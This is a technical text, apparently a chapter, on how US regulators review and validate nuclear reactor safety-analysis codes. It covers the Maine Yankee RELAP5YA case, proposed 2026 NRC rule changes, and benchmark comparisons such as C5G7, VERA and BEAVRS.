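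The next step is to rank the physical phenomena by their effect on those figures. High-ranked phenomena need accurate models and detailed testing, while a rough approximation is enough for low-ranked ones. Rankings differ even between accidents that sound alike. If a large pipe breaks in a PWR, the outcome depends heavily on how much emergency water escapes through the break before reaching the core, and on how the core refills from below. Federal rules from 1974 prescribed how to model both. According to an NRC task group's history of these codes, included in Thompson (1997), *Response to OIG Event Inquiry 96-04S Regarding Maine Yankee*, PWR makers already knew that some of those features did not fit small breaks, so they developed separate models. Makers of boiling water reactors did not develop separate models, partly because the physics in those reactors changes less with the size of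 the break.

A mistake in the ranking is hard to catch later. If the experts wrongly rank a phenomenon low, the developer models it crudely and runs few tests that could expose the error.

In the third stage, the developer gathers an assessment base, the measurements used to test the model. These come mainly from separate-effects tests, which isolate one phenomenon, such as the flow through a crack, and integral tests, which run many phenomena together in a scaled-down plant. A small rig doesn't behave exactly like a reactor, so the developer also has to work out which effects the change of scale distorts. Records from real plant upsets usually count only as supporting evidence, because plant instruments seldom measure enough detail to test a specific model.

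The developer then builds a model or adapts an existing one. Its main equations, which describe the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, are nearly exact. But there are more unknowns than equations, so the developer adds "closure relations", which are often approximations that apply over a much narrower range. The NRC's example is Newton's law of cooling. A code that uses it to calculate heat loss from a metal surface is limited to cases where thermal radiation is negligible, even though the code's conservation equations hold everywhere.

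Last, the developer judges whether the model is adequate. For a realistic model, the combined uncertainty of the code and its application must be smaller than the design margin. If a code predicts a peak of 1,900°F and the limit is 2,200°F, for instance, an uncertainty of 350°F would be too large because the margin is only 300°F. Since 1988, utilities have been able to use either a realistic model with a calculated uncertainty or an older Appendix K model, which uses prescribed pessimistic assumptions and needs no uncertainty calculation.

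### What reviewers check

The reviewer's plan follows the developer's work closely:

| Developer's stage | What the NRC reviewer checks |
|---|---|
| Purpose and figures of merit | The submission names the accidents and plant configurations that the model will serve |
| Ranking | The process had a clear structure, and the code has a good enough model of each important phenomenon |
| Assessment base | Separate-effects and integral tests span the full range of conditions in the accident |
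| Model | The theory manual gives the origin and limits of the closure relations |
| Adequacy | Predictions agree with all the important measurements, and the uncertainty fits within the margin |

The last row requires *all* the important measurements because errors can cancel. A code might predict too much flow out of the break and too much cooling of the fuel, and so get the fuel temperature right. In a reactor with different proportions, the two errors might no longer balance. Comparing the predicted flow with the measured flow would expose the problem.

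Reviewers also expect the developer to have run every test on the frozen version of the model that the NRC is reviewing. The developer must justify results from other versions case by case, because even small changes can affect results unexpectedly. The code options in the tests must match those in the plant calculation. The documentation must be good enough for a qualified engineer to follow without asking the person who wrote the code.

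Industry representatives objected to the burden of this process when the NRC consulted them on an earlier draft. They complained mainly that a small change to an approved method might have to go through the full process, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1120 and Standard Review Plan Section 15.0.2* (2002). The NRC staff responded by adding a graded approach, which sets out how far a developer may shorten the process for a particular application. The committee, a body of outside experts that advises the NRC, agreed with this approach.

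The review plan similarly lets reviewers examine only the new material when a developer changes a model that the NRC has already accepted, as long as nothing in that material undermines the earlier approval or its range of use. This saves a great deal of work, but it conflicts somewhat with the warning about small changes, because somebody has to decide that a change is minor before anyone has fully tested its effects.

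Under the 2006 notice, models that the NRC had already approved did not have to meet the new guidance, so a code from the 1980s could remain in use without going through the five stages.

### Topical reports and conditions

A developer usually seeks approval through topical reports. Thompson describes three kinds of document for emergency cooling analysis. The first describes the computer codes and often compares them with experiments. The second, the applications report, explains how to use the codes together to analyse a complete accident. The third applies the method to one plant, or a group of similar plants, and derives the operating limits. A utility that adopts a vendor's approved method may need to submit only this plant analysis.

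NRC reviewers send the developer written questions, often in many rounds, and then issue a safety evaluation, which usually accepts the method with conditions. These conditions may restrict the reactor type, the event or the options in the code, and a few of the evaluations that the task group examined imposed nine or more. An approval can also be narrow in scope. For example, the NRC's archive lists a PWR reload method whose report covers only steady-state nuclear analysis. A utility could use it to calculate power peaks in normal operation, but would need another approved method to analyse a broken steam line.

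The phrase "approved code" is misleading by itself, because an approval applies to a version of the code, for a stated purpose, under stated conditions. Users have to know all three, but the documentation did not always make them clear. The task group found reports in which the NRC's conditions differed from those in the attached contractor's evaluation. It also had trouble finding the approved versions in documents from before the mid-1980s.

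### Breaking trust into claims

Reviewers also have to decide how much evidence is enough, and NRC staff have written down their reasoning for one family of models. In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, a draft issued for public comment in 2019, Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues drew on 40 years of the agency's reviews. They use "critical boiling transition" for losses of cooling such as departure from nucleate boiling in a PWR and drying of the water film on the rods in a boiling water reactor. Developers fit these models to bundle tests like General Electric's, and plants use the models to derive safety limits.

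The framework is an argument in the form of a tree. At the top stands the claim that the model is credible. Each claim divides into narrower ones until a reviewer can check each of them directly against evidence. Here is part of the tree, with the claims in simplified wording:

```
G   The model is credible for reactor safety analysis
|
|-- G1  The experimental data are sound
|     |-- G1.1  The test facility is credible
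|     |-- G1.2  The measurements are accurate
|     `-- G1.3  The tests reproduce local conditions in the fuel
|
|-- G2  The developer had good reasons for the model's design
|     |-- G2.1  Its mathematical form suits the physics
|     `-- G2.2  The method for fitting its coefficients is sound
|
`-- G3  Validation gives a reliable measure of its error
      |-- G3.1  The error calculation is correct
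      |-- G3.2  The data cover the range of use
      |     |-- G3.2.4  Data are dense where analysts expect to use it
      |     |-- G3.2.5  Sparse regions have a justification
      |     `-- G3.2.6  The code restricts use to the stated range
      |-- G3.3  The error is consistent across the data
      |     |-- G3.3.1  Unlike data sets stay separate
      |     |-- G3.3.2  Developers have found any unsafe subregions
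      |     `-- G3.3.3  Predictions follow sensible trends
      |-- G3.4  The uncertainty calculation is sound
      `-- G3.5  Plant analysts run the model as its validators did
```

The evidence for G1.3, the claim about local conditions, concerns whether the test bundle had the same dimensions as real fuel, the same spacer grids holding the rods apart, and suitable patterns of power along and across the bundle. Measurements from a bundle with the wrong grids could be very precise and still not represent conditions in real fuel.

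G3.3.2 guards against a small average error that hides a larger error in one region. Suppose a developer has 1,000 test points. The model is right on average for 900 of them, but it overestimates the safe power by 5 percent for the other 100, all at low flow. The average error over all the points is only 0.5 percent. A core designed by hand might never come near the low-flow region, but a search tool that looks for the largest apparent margin could favor that region through selection bias.

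G2.2 and G3.2 also require the developer to identify which data were used to fit the model and which to validate it. Without that record, a reviewer cannot tell whether the reported error was measured on the fitting data.

With this layout, a reviewer can accept most of a developer's case and still identify the exact claim that lacks support. Its main limitation is that it is based on what NRC staff learned to look for in past reviews, so the tree may have no branch for a kind of failure they never encountered.

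### Showing that the users are competent

The NRC addressed how utilities should qualify to do their own safety analysis in Generic Letter 83-11, dated 8 February 1983. A utility that wants to run a complex code itself must submit comparison calculations made by its own staff, not the vendor, to show that they can use the code. A year later, Duke Power sent the NRC evidence of this sort, comparing predicted and measured boron concentrations.

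The 2005 review plan adds some protection against user error. The user manual should state which options the analyst must choose for each type of accident. Either the code should stop with an error message when a required input is missing or a value is outside the acceptable range, or a second person should check the input independently. The uncertainty analysis must also include the user's choices, such as how finely to divide the plant into blocks for the calculation.

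### Quality assurance

Since 1970, Appendix B of the NRC's main reactor regulations has set the requirements for quality assurance, the planned and recorded work that gives people reason to trust a component or calculation. The review plan applies these requirements to codes and calls for procedures to control versions, test changes, report and correct errors, and train developers and analysts.

The procedures the NRC published in 2000 for the codes it develops itself show what such a program involves day to day. The six phases of work are initial planning, requirements, design, coding, testing, and installation. At each phase, someone other than the author, preferably a peer, checks the product against the requirements set in the previous phase.

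The procedures use a new model of flow through a broken pipe as an example. One review confirms that the mathematics represents the flow and should be accurate enough. The next confirms that the software design matches the mathematics, and a third confirms that the program matches the design. The procedures treat all three as verification, although the first overlaps with what the IAEA would call validation.

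The developers then test the finished code against experiments, exact solutions and other validated programs, and as they do so they write the guidelines that future users will follow. After delivery, people who did not develop the code repeat those tests using the same guidelines and add some of their own. A named "code custodian" looks after the software and controls its versions, and anyone who finds an error fills in a trouble report.

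These procedures are good at catching a mistyped equation or an untested update, but they depend on the requirements being right. If the planners left out an important phenomenon, every later phase could still pass its check.

### Changing a method and reporting errors

Developers constantly change analysis codes to fix bugs, add new fuel types and move the software to new computers. The rules are meant to allow these changes without an unnoticed loss of safety margin.

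10 CFR 50.46 governs loss-of-coolant analysis. It lets the owner of a model correct or change it without asking the NRC first, but the licensee must report changes at least once a year, and within 30 days if they are significant. A change or error is significant if it moves the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F. The rule adds up successive changes by their absolute size, so if one correction raises the temperature by 30°F and another lowers it by 30°F, the total is 60°F and the licensee has to report within 30 days. This is sensible because two large errors that cancel are still a sign of trouble in the code.

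For other analyses in a plant's safety report, 10 CFR 50.59 requires a licence amendment for certain changes, including a departure from the method of evaluation that the report describes. In its July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC explains that when it wrote this provision in 1999, it meant to give licensees only slight freedom to adopt methods that produce less cautious results.

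The same document recalls a rule of comparison that NRC staff set out in 1997. To find out what a plant change does, an analyst must calculate the plant before and after the change *with the same method*. Some invented numbers show why:

| Calculated peak temperature | Before the plant change | After the plant change |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1,950°F | 2,010°F |
| New method | 1,860°F | 1,920°F |

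By either method, the change heats the fuel by 60°F. But a utility that compared the old method's result for the original plant with the new method's result for the changed plant would see a drop from 1,950°F to 1,920°F, and might conclude that the change made the plant safer.

Errors can surface long after approval, when many plants already rely on the code. A separate regulation, 10 CFR Part 21, requires suppliers and plant owners to tell the NRC about defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. It covers safety-related design and analysis services as well as hardware. Fuel vendors, including General Electric, have used it to report faults in their methods.

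### Maine Yankee

The history in Thompson's paper shows how most of the safeguards described above could be formally in place and still fail together. On 4 December 1995 the NRC received an anonymous allegation that Yankee Atomic Electric Company, which did the safety analysis for the Maine Yankee nuclear plant, had knowingly performed inadequate analyses of emergency cooling and the containment building to support increases in reactor power.

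Maine Yankee's original licence allowed 2,440 megawatts of heat. The NRC raised the limit to 2,630 in 1978 and to 2,700 in 1989, both times based on the same emergency cooling model from the reactor's maker, Combustion Engineering. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that a small break might be more dangerous than a large one. It told utilities to justify their small-break models or submit better ones, and then to send in calculations for each plant.

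Yankee Atomic submitted a code called RELAP5YA to the NRC in October 1982. After a six-year review, the NRC approved the code for Maine Yankee in January 1989, subject to conditions.

The NRC then failed to follow up properly. In May 1989 someone from the plant phoned the NRC's project manager to say that the new model was working and that the company would use it for the next fuel reload, Cycle 12. Three days later the project manager wrote back, "Since this constitutes implementation, this closes item II.K.3.31", the item that required the plant calculations. No technical reviewer had looked at it, and none of the several NRC staff on the letter's distribution list questioned it.

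The company did not use RELAP5YA for Cycle 12. It first applied the code to the plant in 1993, well into Cycle 13, and did not submit the analysis for review. It used the code in a way that broke the conditions of the approval.

After the allegation, the NRC moved quickly. It sent a team to Yankee Atomic's headquarters that same month, and on 3 January 1996 it ordered the plant, which was already shut down for repairs, to run at no more than 2,440 megawatts when it restarted. That was almost 10 percent below its previous limit. The agency's Inspector General, who investigates the NRC itself, reported in May. Among the nine findings:

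- NRC staff did not know until December 1995 that the company was breaking five of the approval's conditions.
- They had reviewed the code separately from its application to the plant, although they normally reviewed the two together.
- The agency had no formal system for tracking what licensees had promised to do.
- One former project manager said he avoided taking notes of conversations with licensees, and would later destroy any that he took.

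The Inspector General also found that the company had not reported its modifications to RELAP5YA, or its problems with the code, as 10 CFR 50.46 required.

These findings concern whether the analysis met the rules. They don't establish that a real accident would have overheated the fuel, because a company can violate a condition without making its result dangerously wrong. But nobody could rely on the result, and the NRC had let the plant run at higher power on the assumption that the analysis complied.

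An NRC task group then looked for the same weaknesses elsewhere. It examined 14 vendor methods for emergency cooling analysis and several that utilities had developed or adapted, and found no record that staff had verified compliance with the conditions in any of the approvals. The two methods that had run into trouble, RELAP5YA and a large-break model from Siemens, were also the only two whose developers had not submitted a sample application of the method to a plant. Two cases are weak evidence, and the group said only that the omission may have contributed. The explanation is plausible, though, because a reviewer who sees only the code and its benchmarks cannot tell that the owner plans to use it differently. The group recommended that the NRC require sample applications.

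The case also cast doubt on whether the NRC could enforce conditions in a safety evaluation, so managers told staff to stop imposing them. Licensees and vendors would instead have to commit to the restrictions themselves. But according to the agency's lawyers, such commitments have no legal force unless the NRC issues an order or writes them into the licence. According to ACRS's 2002 letter, the Maine Yankee findings were one of two origins of the guidance that became Regulatory Guide 1.203 and section 15.0.2.

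### What the NRC changed in 2026

President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to revise its regulations wholesale. By late October 2026 the agency had proposed changes to its rules on methods, quality assurance and defect reporting, but the older versions were still in force. gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, reported on 28 October that the first major reactor rule to become final under the order lets applicants for commercial reactors use evidence from demonstration reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorized. The NRC describes this as an additional way to demonstrate a design's safety functions.

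| Subject | Action in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to methods | Proposed in July | Many changes would no longer need NRC review if the licensee has an approved program for checking models |
| Quality assurance | Proposed in July | A shorter alternative to Appendix B for repeat builds of a reactor design |
| Defect reporting | Proposed in September | Would clarify and update the requirements |
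| Evidence from government reactors | Final in October | Applicants can build on earlier federal authorizations |
| Advisory committee reviews | Direct final rule announced in November | The committee would concentrate on novel or safety-significant matters |

The September proposal would also cut routine reporting and record-keeping, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). In June, the NRC had endorsed an industry method that uses risk estimates to decide which plant changes need approval. The method applies to plants that follow a newer licensing approach intended for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, so it has little bearing on reloads in today's fleet.

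Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to focus the advisory committee's expertise where it matters most. The committee took part in about half of the emergency cooling reviews that the Maine Yankee task group examined. It may review fewer emergency cooling codes for familiar reactors in future.

The July proposal is by far the longest, at just over 550 pages. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gives 31 August as the deadline for comments. Besides the changes in the table, the proposal would remove the explicit requirement to evaluate the ejection or drop of a control rod, two events that Duke's designers checked for in every reload. It would also let applicants propose a different accident as the test of their reactivity controls.

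The new quality rules, called Appendix T, would be open only to applicants building further copies of an existing plant with its safety equipment unchanged. They cover design and analysis software throughout its life. They could end NRC oversight of some suppliers, on the grounds that inspectors have already examined those suppliers for the first plant. ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) found the appendix adequate and suggested that the NRC consider opening it to first-of-a-kind plants too.

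The proposal on methods goes furthest. A licensee would set up a program of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification for the NRC to approve. For low- or medium-risk models, the licensee could then make changes that now need an amendment. How thoroughly it had to check a model would depend on the model's role in a decision and the harm an error could do. The NRC argues that computing power and data have improved so much since 1999 that developers can now refine methods much faster, and that other industries are moving away from reviewing models one at a time. A six-year review like RELAP5YA's gives utilities a reason to stay with an older, less accurate code.

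The advisory committee accepted the trade, reasoning that the approved program makes up for the loss of detailed review. It expected established vendors to benefit most, because they have decades of test data and operating experience to check their models against. It doubted that developers of new reactor types could easily do the same.

A well-designed program would not remove the difficulty seen at Maine Yankee, where the NRC had reviewed the code itself and written conditions for its use, but did not find out for almost seven years that the company was ignoring them. Under the proposal, the agency would know less about each model and depend more on the licensee to follow its own procedures. Whether this works will depend largely on how often inspectors examine individual models that a program has passed, and on whether they check the plant calculation as well as the code.

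## Testing the code on benchmark problems

A benchmark is a test problem with a fixed description and a reference answer that analysts trust more than the code they are testing. Reviewers expect benchmark results with any code submitted for approval, but benchmarks differ greatly in what a good result proves. Engineers usually start with problems simple enough to solve exactly and work up to comparing the code's results with records from running reactors.

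| Benchmark | Source of the reference answer | What agreement supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | Mathematics | The program solves its equations correctly | Whether the equations describe a reactor |
| Code-to-code problem | A more detailed calculation | The code's approximations work for this problem | Errors in data or assumptions that both codes share |
| Critical experiment | Measurements on a small reactor at almost no power | The method and the nuclear data work together | Heating, coolant flow and burnup |
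| Operating plant | Measurements at startup and through the cycle | The whole chain of calculation, including the analyst's input | Which part of the chain caused an error |

### Problems with exact solutions

Imagine a slab of uniform reactor material of thickness *a*, endless in the other two directions, with no neutrons at its faces. If all the neutrons have the same energy, the diffusion equation has an exact solution. The flux forms half a sine wave across the slab, and

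$$k = \frac{\nu\Sigma_f}{\Sigma_a + D\,(\pi/a)^2}$$

where Σ<sub>a</sub> is the absorption cross section. With some invented values (*a* = 100 cm, *D* = 1 cm, Σ<sub>a</sub> = 0.02 and νΣ<sub>f</sub> = 0.025 per cm), *k* is 1.19122. The reference has no uncertainty beyond rounding.

A simple program that calculates the flux at points 10 cm apart gets 1.19168, which is 0.00046 too high. With points 5 cm apart the error is 0.00012, and at 2.5 cm it is 0.00003. In theory, halving the spacing should cut this numerical method's error to a quarter. The rate at which the error shrinks is a more sensitive test than its size, because if the error only halves, the programmer has probably made a mistake, perhaps at the boundary, even though the answer still looks accurate.

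### Comparing one code with another

Nobody can solve a realistic core exactly, so the next benchmarks use a slower, more detailed calculation as the reference. The best-known example is C5G7, which tests whether a code can calculate the power of each rod without first averaging an assembly into a uniform block. It models a quarter of a small core with water on two sides. Two of the four assemblies contain uranium fuel, and the other two contain mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which includes plutonium. Every participant gets the same dimensions and the same cross sections in seven energy groups.

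The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Benchmark on Deterministic Transport Calculations Without Spatial Homogenisation* (2003) compares 20 solutions to the two-dimensional version with a Monte Carlo reference from Argonne National Laboratory. The comparison covers *k* and the power of all 1,056 fuel rods. The table shows six of the solutions.

| Code | Error in *k* | Error in hottest rod's power | Largest error in any rod |
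|---|---|---|---|
| MCCG3D | +0.002% | −0.01% | 0.63% |
| VARIANT-ISE | +0.076% | −0.07% | 0.54% |
| PARTISN | −0.015% | +0.18% | 5.23% |
| GEFCOP | −0.021% | −0.10% | 10.16% |
| HELIOS | +0.569% | +0.49% | 2.27% |
| COHINT | −0.948% | −4.11% | 11.36% |
| *Reference uncertainty (98% confidence)* | ±0.008% | ±0.16% | ±0.21% to ±0.58% |

GEFCOP looks excellent on *k* and on the hottest rod, but its power for another rod is wrong by 10 percent. That error matters in a search tool because moving fuel around may make a different rod the hottest. HELIOS has the second-largest error in *k* of the 20 solutions but still predicts rod powers fairly well. A good result for one quantity is therefore weak evidence about another.

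The VERA core physics problems add complications gradually, because a single large problem doesn't reveal where an error came from. VERA is a detailed reactor simulator built by CASL, a US government-funded consortium of laboratories and companies. The nine problems in CASL's *VERA Core Physics Benchmark Problem Results* (2017) run from a single fuel rod to a full core burning through a cycle at Watts Bar 1 in Tennessee. Monte Carlo calculations provide the reference for the first five. If a code handles one rod well but fails on an assembly, the analyst knows to look at how it treats neighbouring rods, control rods or absorbers.

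Such comparisons work only if everyone solves the same problem. CASL's *Specifications for the VERA Depletion Benchmark Suite* (2015) prescribes the number of atoms of each kind in every material, because analysts who calculated these numbers themselves might start with slightly different fuel. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) later turned part of the VERA set into a benchmark for any code, with five exercises from the first two cycles at Watts Bar 1.

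Idaho National Laboratory has used the Watts Bar problems to test evaluators meant for its genetic algorithm. *Development and Demonstration of a Risk-Informed Approach* (Choi, Abdo and colleagues, 2022) compares SIMULATE-3 and PARCS with VERA on problems ranging from single rods to the power distribution across the core. This comparison is sensible before a search starts, but it can't expose an error that VERA shares.

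### Critical experiments

In a critical experiment, physicists assemble enough fuel to sustain a chain reaction at almost no power. Steady power means that *k* is 1, so the uncertainty in the reference comes mainly from the dimensions and composition of the assembly.

Two international handbooks collect such experiments, one for criticality safety and one for reactor physics. Evaluators go back to the original records, estimate the effect of each uncertain dimension and write a description that others can model. One of the simplest entries is Godiva, a bare sphere of highly enriched uranium metal at Los Alamos. The benchmark model has a radius of 8.74 cm and a *k* of 1.000 ± 0.001. Calculations of *k* with the American nuclear data library of the 1990s were 0.3 to 0.4 percent too low, while those with its 2006 successor agreed with the benchmark within the uncertainty.

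Experiments with rods in water more closely resemble a power reactor. For a test of MOX fuel at the VENUS-2 facility in Belgium, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2003) collected more than 20 solutions from 12 participants. Calculations in an earlier two-dimensional exercise had overestimated fission rates in the MOX rods and slightly underestimated them in the uranium rods. A designer mixing the two fuels would want to know that the errors change sign at the boundary between them. *Benchmark on the KRITZ-2 LEU and MOX critical Experiments* used 13 solutions from seven countries and also compared accuracy for the two fuels.

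### Operating plants

Only a running plant tests the neutron, heat, coolant and burnup calculations together. *Benchmark for Evaluation And Validation of Reactor Simulations* (BEAVRS; Horelik, Herman and colleagues, 2018) describes two cycles of a commercial PWR whose owner provided the data on condition of anonymity. Detectors measured the neutron flux along the height of 58 of the core's 193 assemblies. Analysts can compare their calculations with these flux maps, the startup tests and the boron concentration through both cycles.

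The BEAVRS description runs to more than 100 pages, but the utility could not supply all the data. Horelik and colleagues took some control rod dimensions from a report on another plant, Catawba, and assumed that 5 percent of the water bypasses the fuel. They warn that analysts will need to make further assumptions. If a code's results disagree with BEAVRS, the cause may therefore be the code, the assumptions or the measurements.

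The published results for Watts Bar 2 show roughly how accurate a modern code can be on this kind of test. Godfrey and Franceschini, in *Watts Bar Nuclear Unit 2 Startup Experience*, compared VERA with 12 flux maps taken as the plant raised its power in 2016. The typical (root-mean-square) difference was 3.3 percent for all the detector wires and 2.2 percent for the wires that span the full height of the core. Simulating more than 4,000 hours of operation took about 900,000 processor-core hours, far too many for use inside a search.

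### From comparisons to a claimed accuracy

A utility has to turn comparisons like these into a number it can use in a safety calculation. Duke Power's 1984 report for its McGuire and Catawba plants shows the steps unusually clearly.

Boron concentration is the simpler case. Duke measured it by titrating a water sample, with an estimated uncertainty of less than 20 ppm. Its three-dimensional simulator, EPRI-NODE-P, underpredicted the concentration by an average of 7 ppm over 19 comparisons at zero power and 41 ppm over 20 comparisons at full power. Flores and colleagues concluded that the simulator was adequate.

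The individual results are less reassuring than the averages. Partway through McGuire 1's first cycle, workers found broken springs on some burnable-poison rods, and Duke removed 94 of the 96 poison assemblies. In the three zero-power comparisons after that change, the simulator's boron predictions were 39 ppm too low on average. In the other 16, the average error was less than 1 ppm. Its predictions of how reactivity responds to warmer water also got worse after the change. At full power, the boron error grew from 20 to 60 ppm during the first 180 days. The averages don't show that the error depends on absorbers and burnup, both of which a search tool can vary.

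The detectors measure the power of assemblies rather than single rods, so Duke needed the ratio of the hottest rod's power to its assembly's average. It calculated this ratio with PDQ07, a two-dimensional diffusion code, and compared the results with those of CASMO-2, a more detailed lattice code. In ten cases with different amounts of absorber and boron, PDQ07 put the hottest rod's power 0.86 to 2.26 percent higher than CASMO-2 did. PDQ07 also overpredicted the hottest rod's power in a set of cold critical experiments. Because these errors were conservative, Duke added no allowance for them. But all ten cases modelled fresh fuel of a single enrichment, because differences between rods are greatest at the start of life.

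For the assembly's power, Duke compared EPRI-NODE-P with measurements from McGuire 1 and from Sequoyah 1, a similar plant in Tennessee. The data came from 37 flux maps. Duke kept the pairs in which both the calculated power *C* and the measured power *M* were at least the core average, which left 846. It then calculated a reliability factor:

$$F = \frac{\bar{M} - \bar{D} + K\,S}{\bar{M}}, \qquad D = C - M$$

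Here the bars mark averages, and *S* is the standard deviation of the differences. *K* is a statistical factor chosen so that, with 95 percent confidence, the allowance covers 95 percent of cases. If the simulator predicts too little power on average, $\bar{D}$ is negative and the factor rises. The numbers were

$$F = \frac{1.131 - 0.002 + 1.7343 \times 0.020}{1.131} = 1.029$$

which Duke rounded up to 1.03. The same method gave 1.06 for the highest power along an assembly's height. As a check, Flores and colleagues multiplied the predictions by these factors and found that 3.4 and 4.1 percent of the measurements were still higher. Both shares are below the permitted 5 percent, but the check used the same data that had produced the factors.

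The factors depend on three assumptions that the arithmetic doesn't test:

- **The measurements are direct.** Only 58 of the 193 assemblies had detectors, so another program estimated the power of the rest.
- **The 846 pairs are independent.** They came from only three stretches of operation, and errors in neighbouring assemblies or successive maps tend to go together. Applying the formula to the stretch without the poison rods gives roughly 1.04 and 1.07.
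- **Future cores resemble the tested ones.** All the data came from first cores, in which every assembly started fresh, but Duke wanted the method for reloads.

Duke also had some evidence from its Oconee plant, where it had already used the same procedure for reloads. Still, if "accurate to 3 percent" appears in a later document, the figure describes one code's predictions of assembly power in two young reactors.

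### Blind predictions and different users

Participants in an open exercise know the reference answer before they submit their own. To guard against tuning, the IAEA recommends blind exercises, in which participants submit without knowing the reference answer.

The startup of Watts Bar 2 was a blind test of VERA (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2019). CASL recorded its predictions in a memo on 1 March 2016, before the reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 23 May at a boron concentration of 1,089 ppm. VERA's prediction was 17 ppm too low, well within the usual acceptance limit of 50 ppm. Its largest error in predicting the strength of a control rod group was 3.4 percent.

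Later versions of VERA reduced the boron error to 2 ppm and then to 0.4 ppm. Godfrey and Franceschini attribute these gains to small improvements in cross sections and fixes for software defects. That may well be right, but the developers knew the measured result by then. In their conclusions, Godfrey and Franceschini praise the accuracy of the advance predictions and then cite the 2 ppm figure, although the blind result was 17 ppm. The test was also fairly easy, since CASL had already compared VERA with data from 12 cycles of Watts Bar 1, a nearly identical reactor.

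Comparing its predictions with VERA's helped Westinghouse, the plant's designer, find a human error in a calculated control rod strength before startup. Westinghouse also found that it had left out some details of the absorber rods and was using an older nuclear data library.

Different people can also get different answers from the same code, which analysts call the user effect. In C5G7, teams at GRS in Germany and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States both used a program called DORT:

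| | Reference | GRS | Oak Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* | 1.186550 | 1.184818 | 1.184960 |
| Hottest rod's power, relative to average | 2.498 | 2.510 | 2.512 |
| Largest error in any rod | | 1.21% | 1.30% |

The two teams' results are much closer to each other than to the reference, probably because participants had little left to decide once they had the geometry and the cross sections. They still had to choose how finely to divide space and the directions in which neutrons travel. Some also submitted runs with coarser divisions, which were almost always much less accurate, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. A plant model leaves far more choices to the user, as Meunier's boron curves for Turkey Point showed.

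### How benchmarks mislead

**Tuning.** When VERA simulated Watts Bar 2 at steady power, the calculated power sometimes swung between the top and bottom of the core in growing waves that did not occur in the real reactor. Fuel absorbs more neutrons as it heats up, which damps such swings, so the analysts artificially raised the model's fuel temperatures by about 50 kelvin on average and by about 250 in rods at twice the average power. This calmed the swings but worsened the predictions of boron and of power across the core. VERA's boron predictions were now 37 ppm too low on average at power, compared with 7 ppm in ten restarts from zero power. Testing only the balance between top and bottom would have shown the improvement but not the worse predictions. Godfrey and Franceschini say the cause of the swings needs more research.

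These boron errors are almost the same as those of Duke's much cruder simulator in 1984, which were 7 and 41 ppm. The similarity shows that a boron comparison reveals little about how detailed a model is. It doesn't show that the codes are equally good, because the plants and the causes of the errors differ.

A code can get *k* almost right while misplacing power within the core, because *k* depends on neutron gains and losses over the whole core. In C5G7, GEFCOP gave the MOX assemblies about 1 percent too much power and the outer uranium assembly 1.5 percent too little, yet its *k* was almost right. High and low errors can also cancel in an average. The C5G7 report puts the average error in *k* at about 0.08 percent. The 20 published errors average 0.07 percent too low when their signs are kept, but their average size is 0.15 percent.

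All C5G7 participants used the same cross sections, so even perfect agreement among their results would not show that the cross sections were right. Critical experiments do test the data, but the people who prepare data libraries also use well-known experiments such as Godiva to adjust the libraries, so agreement with Godiva is partly a result of that adjustment. Two people who recalculate a design separately with the same library can likewise agree even if its data are wrong.

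Benchmark reference data can also contain errors. In 2016 the BEAVRS team corrected a boron concentration from 1,237 to 1,273 ppm, evidently because two digits had been swapped. That 36 ppm difference is larger than many of the code errors in this section. An earlier correction changed a temperature from 560 kelvin to 560 degrees Fahrenheit, which is about 6 kelvin hotter. The current version still has two conflicting boron tables for the first cycle. At 52 days of full-power operation, one gives 623 ppm and the other 590 ppm, with no explanation for the difference.

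The measured BEAVRS power also tilts towards one side of the core, and Horelik and colleagues have no definite explanation. They offer a second set of maps with the tilt removed, which analysts can use at their discretion. A model with a symmetrical core will probably match the corrected maps better, whether or not the correction is valid.

A benchmark problem may not resemble the new design. The C5G7 organizers deliberately chose a problem that needs very fine divisions of space and direction, and they caution against treating it as typical. Using a search tool makes the resemblance harder to judge, because nobody knows at the start which combinations of fuel and absorbers it will select.

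### Measuring similarity

Two cores can look alike but depend on different nuclear data. Analysts measure that dependence with sensitivity coefficients. For a cross section σ, the coefficient is the percentage change in *k* for a 1 percent change in σ:

$$s = \frac{\sigma}{k}\,\frac{\partial k}{\partial \sigma}$$

In the slab at the start of this section, the coefficient for absorption is −0.95, so 1 percent more absorption lowers *k* by 0.95 percent. A real core has thousands of coefficients, one for each isotope, reaction and energy range. Analysts put them in a list **s** and combine it with a table **C** of the uncertainties in the data and the correlations between them. The similarity of an application *A* and a benchmark *B* is then

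$$c_k = \frac{\mathbf{s}_A^{T}\,\mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{s}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{s}_A^{T}\,\mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{s}_A}\;\sqrt{\mathbf{s}_B^{T}\,\mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{s}_B}}$$

This is a correlation. A value of 1 means errors in the data would shift both calculations in the same direction and in proportion, so the error seen in the benchmark is a good guide to the error in the application. A value of 0 means the effect of data errors on the application can't be inferred from the benchmark. Criticality-safety analysts often look for a value of at least 0.9.

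Here is an invented example with three coefficients. The application is a core containing used fuel, in which plutonium has built up.

| | Uranium-235 fission | Uranium-238 capture | Plutonium-239 fission | *c<sub>k</sub>* if all uncertainties are equal | *c<sub>k</sub>* if the plutonium uncertainty is double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.20 | | |
| Fresh uranium lattice | 0.45 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
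| Mixed uranium–plutonium lattice | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

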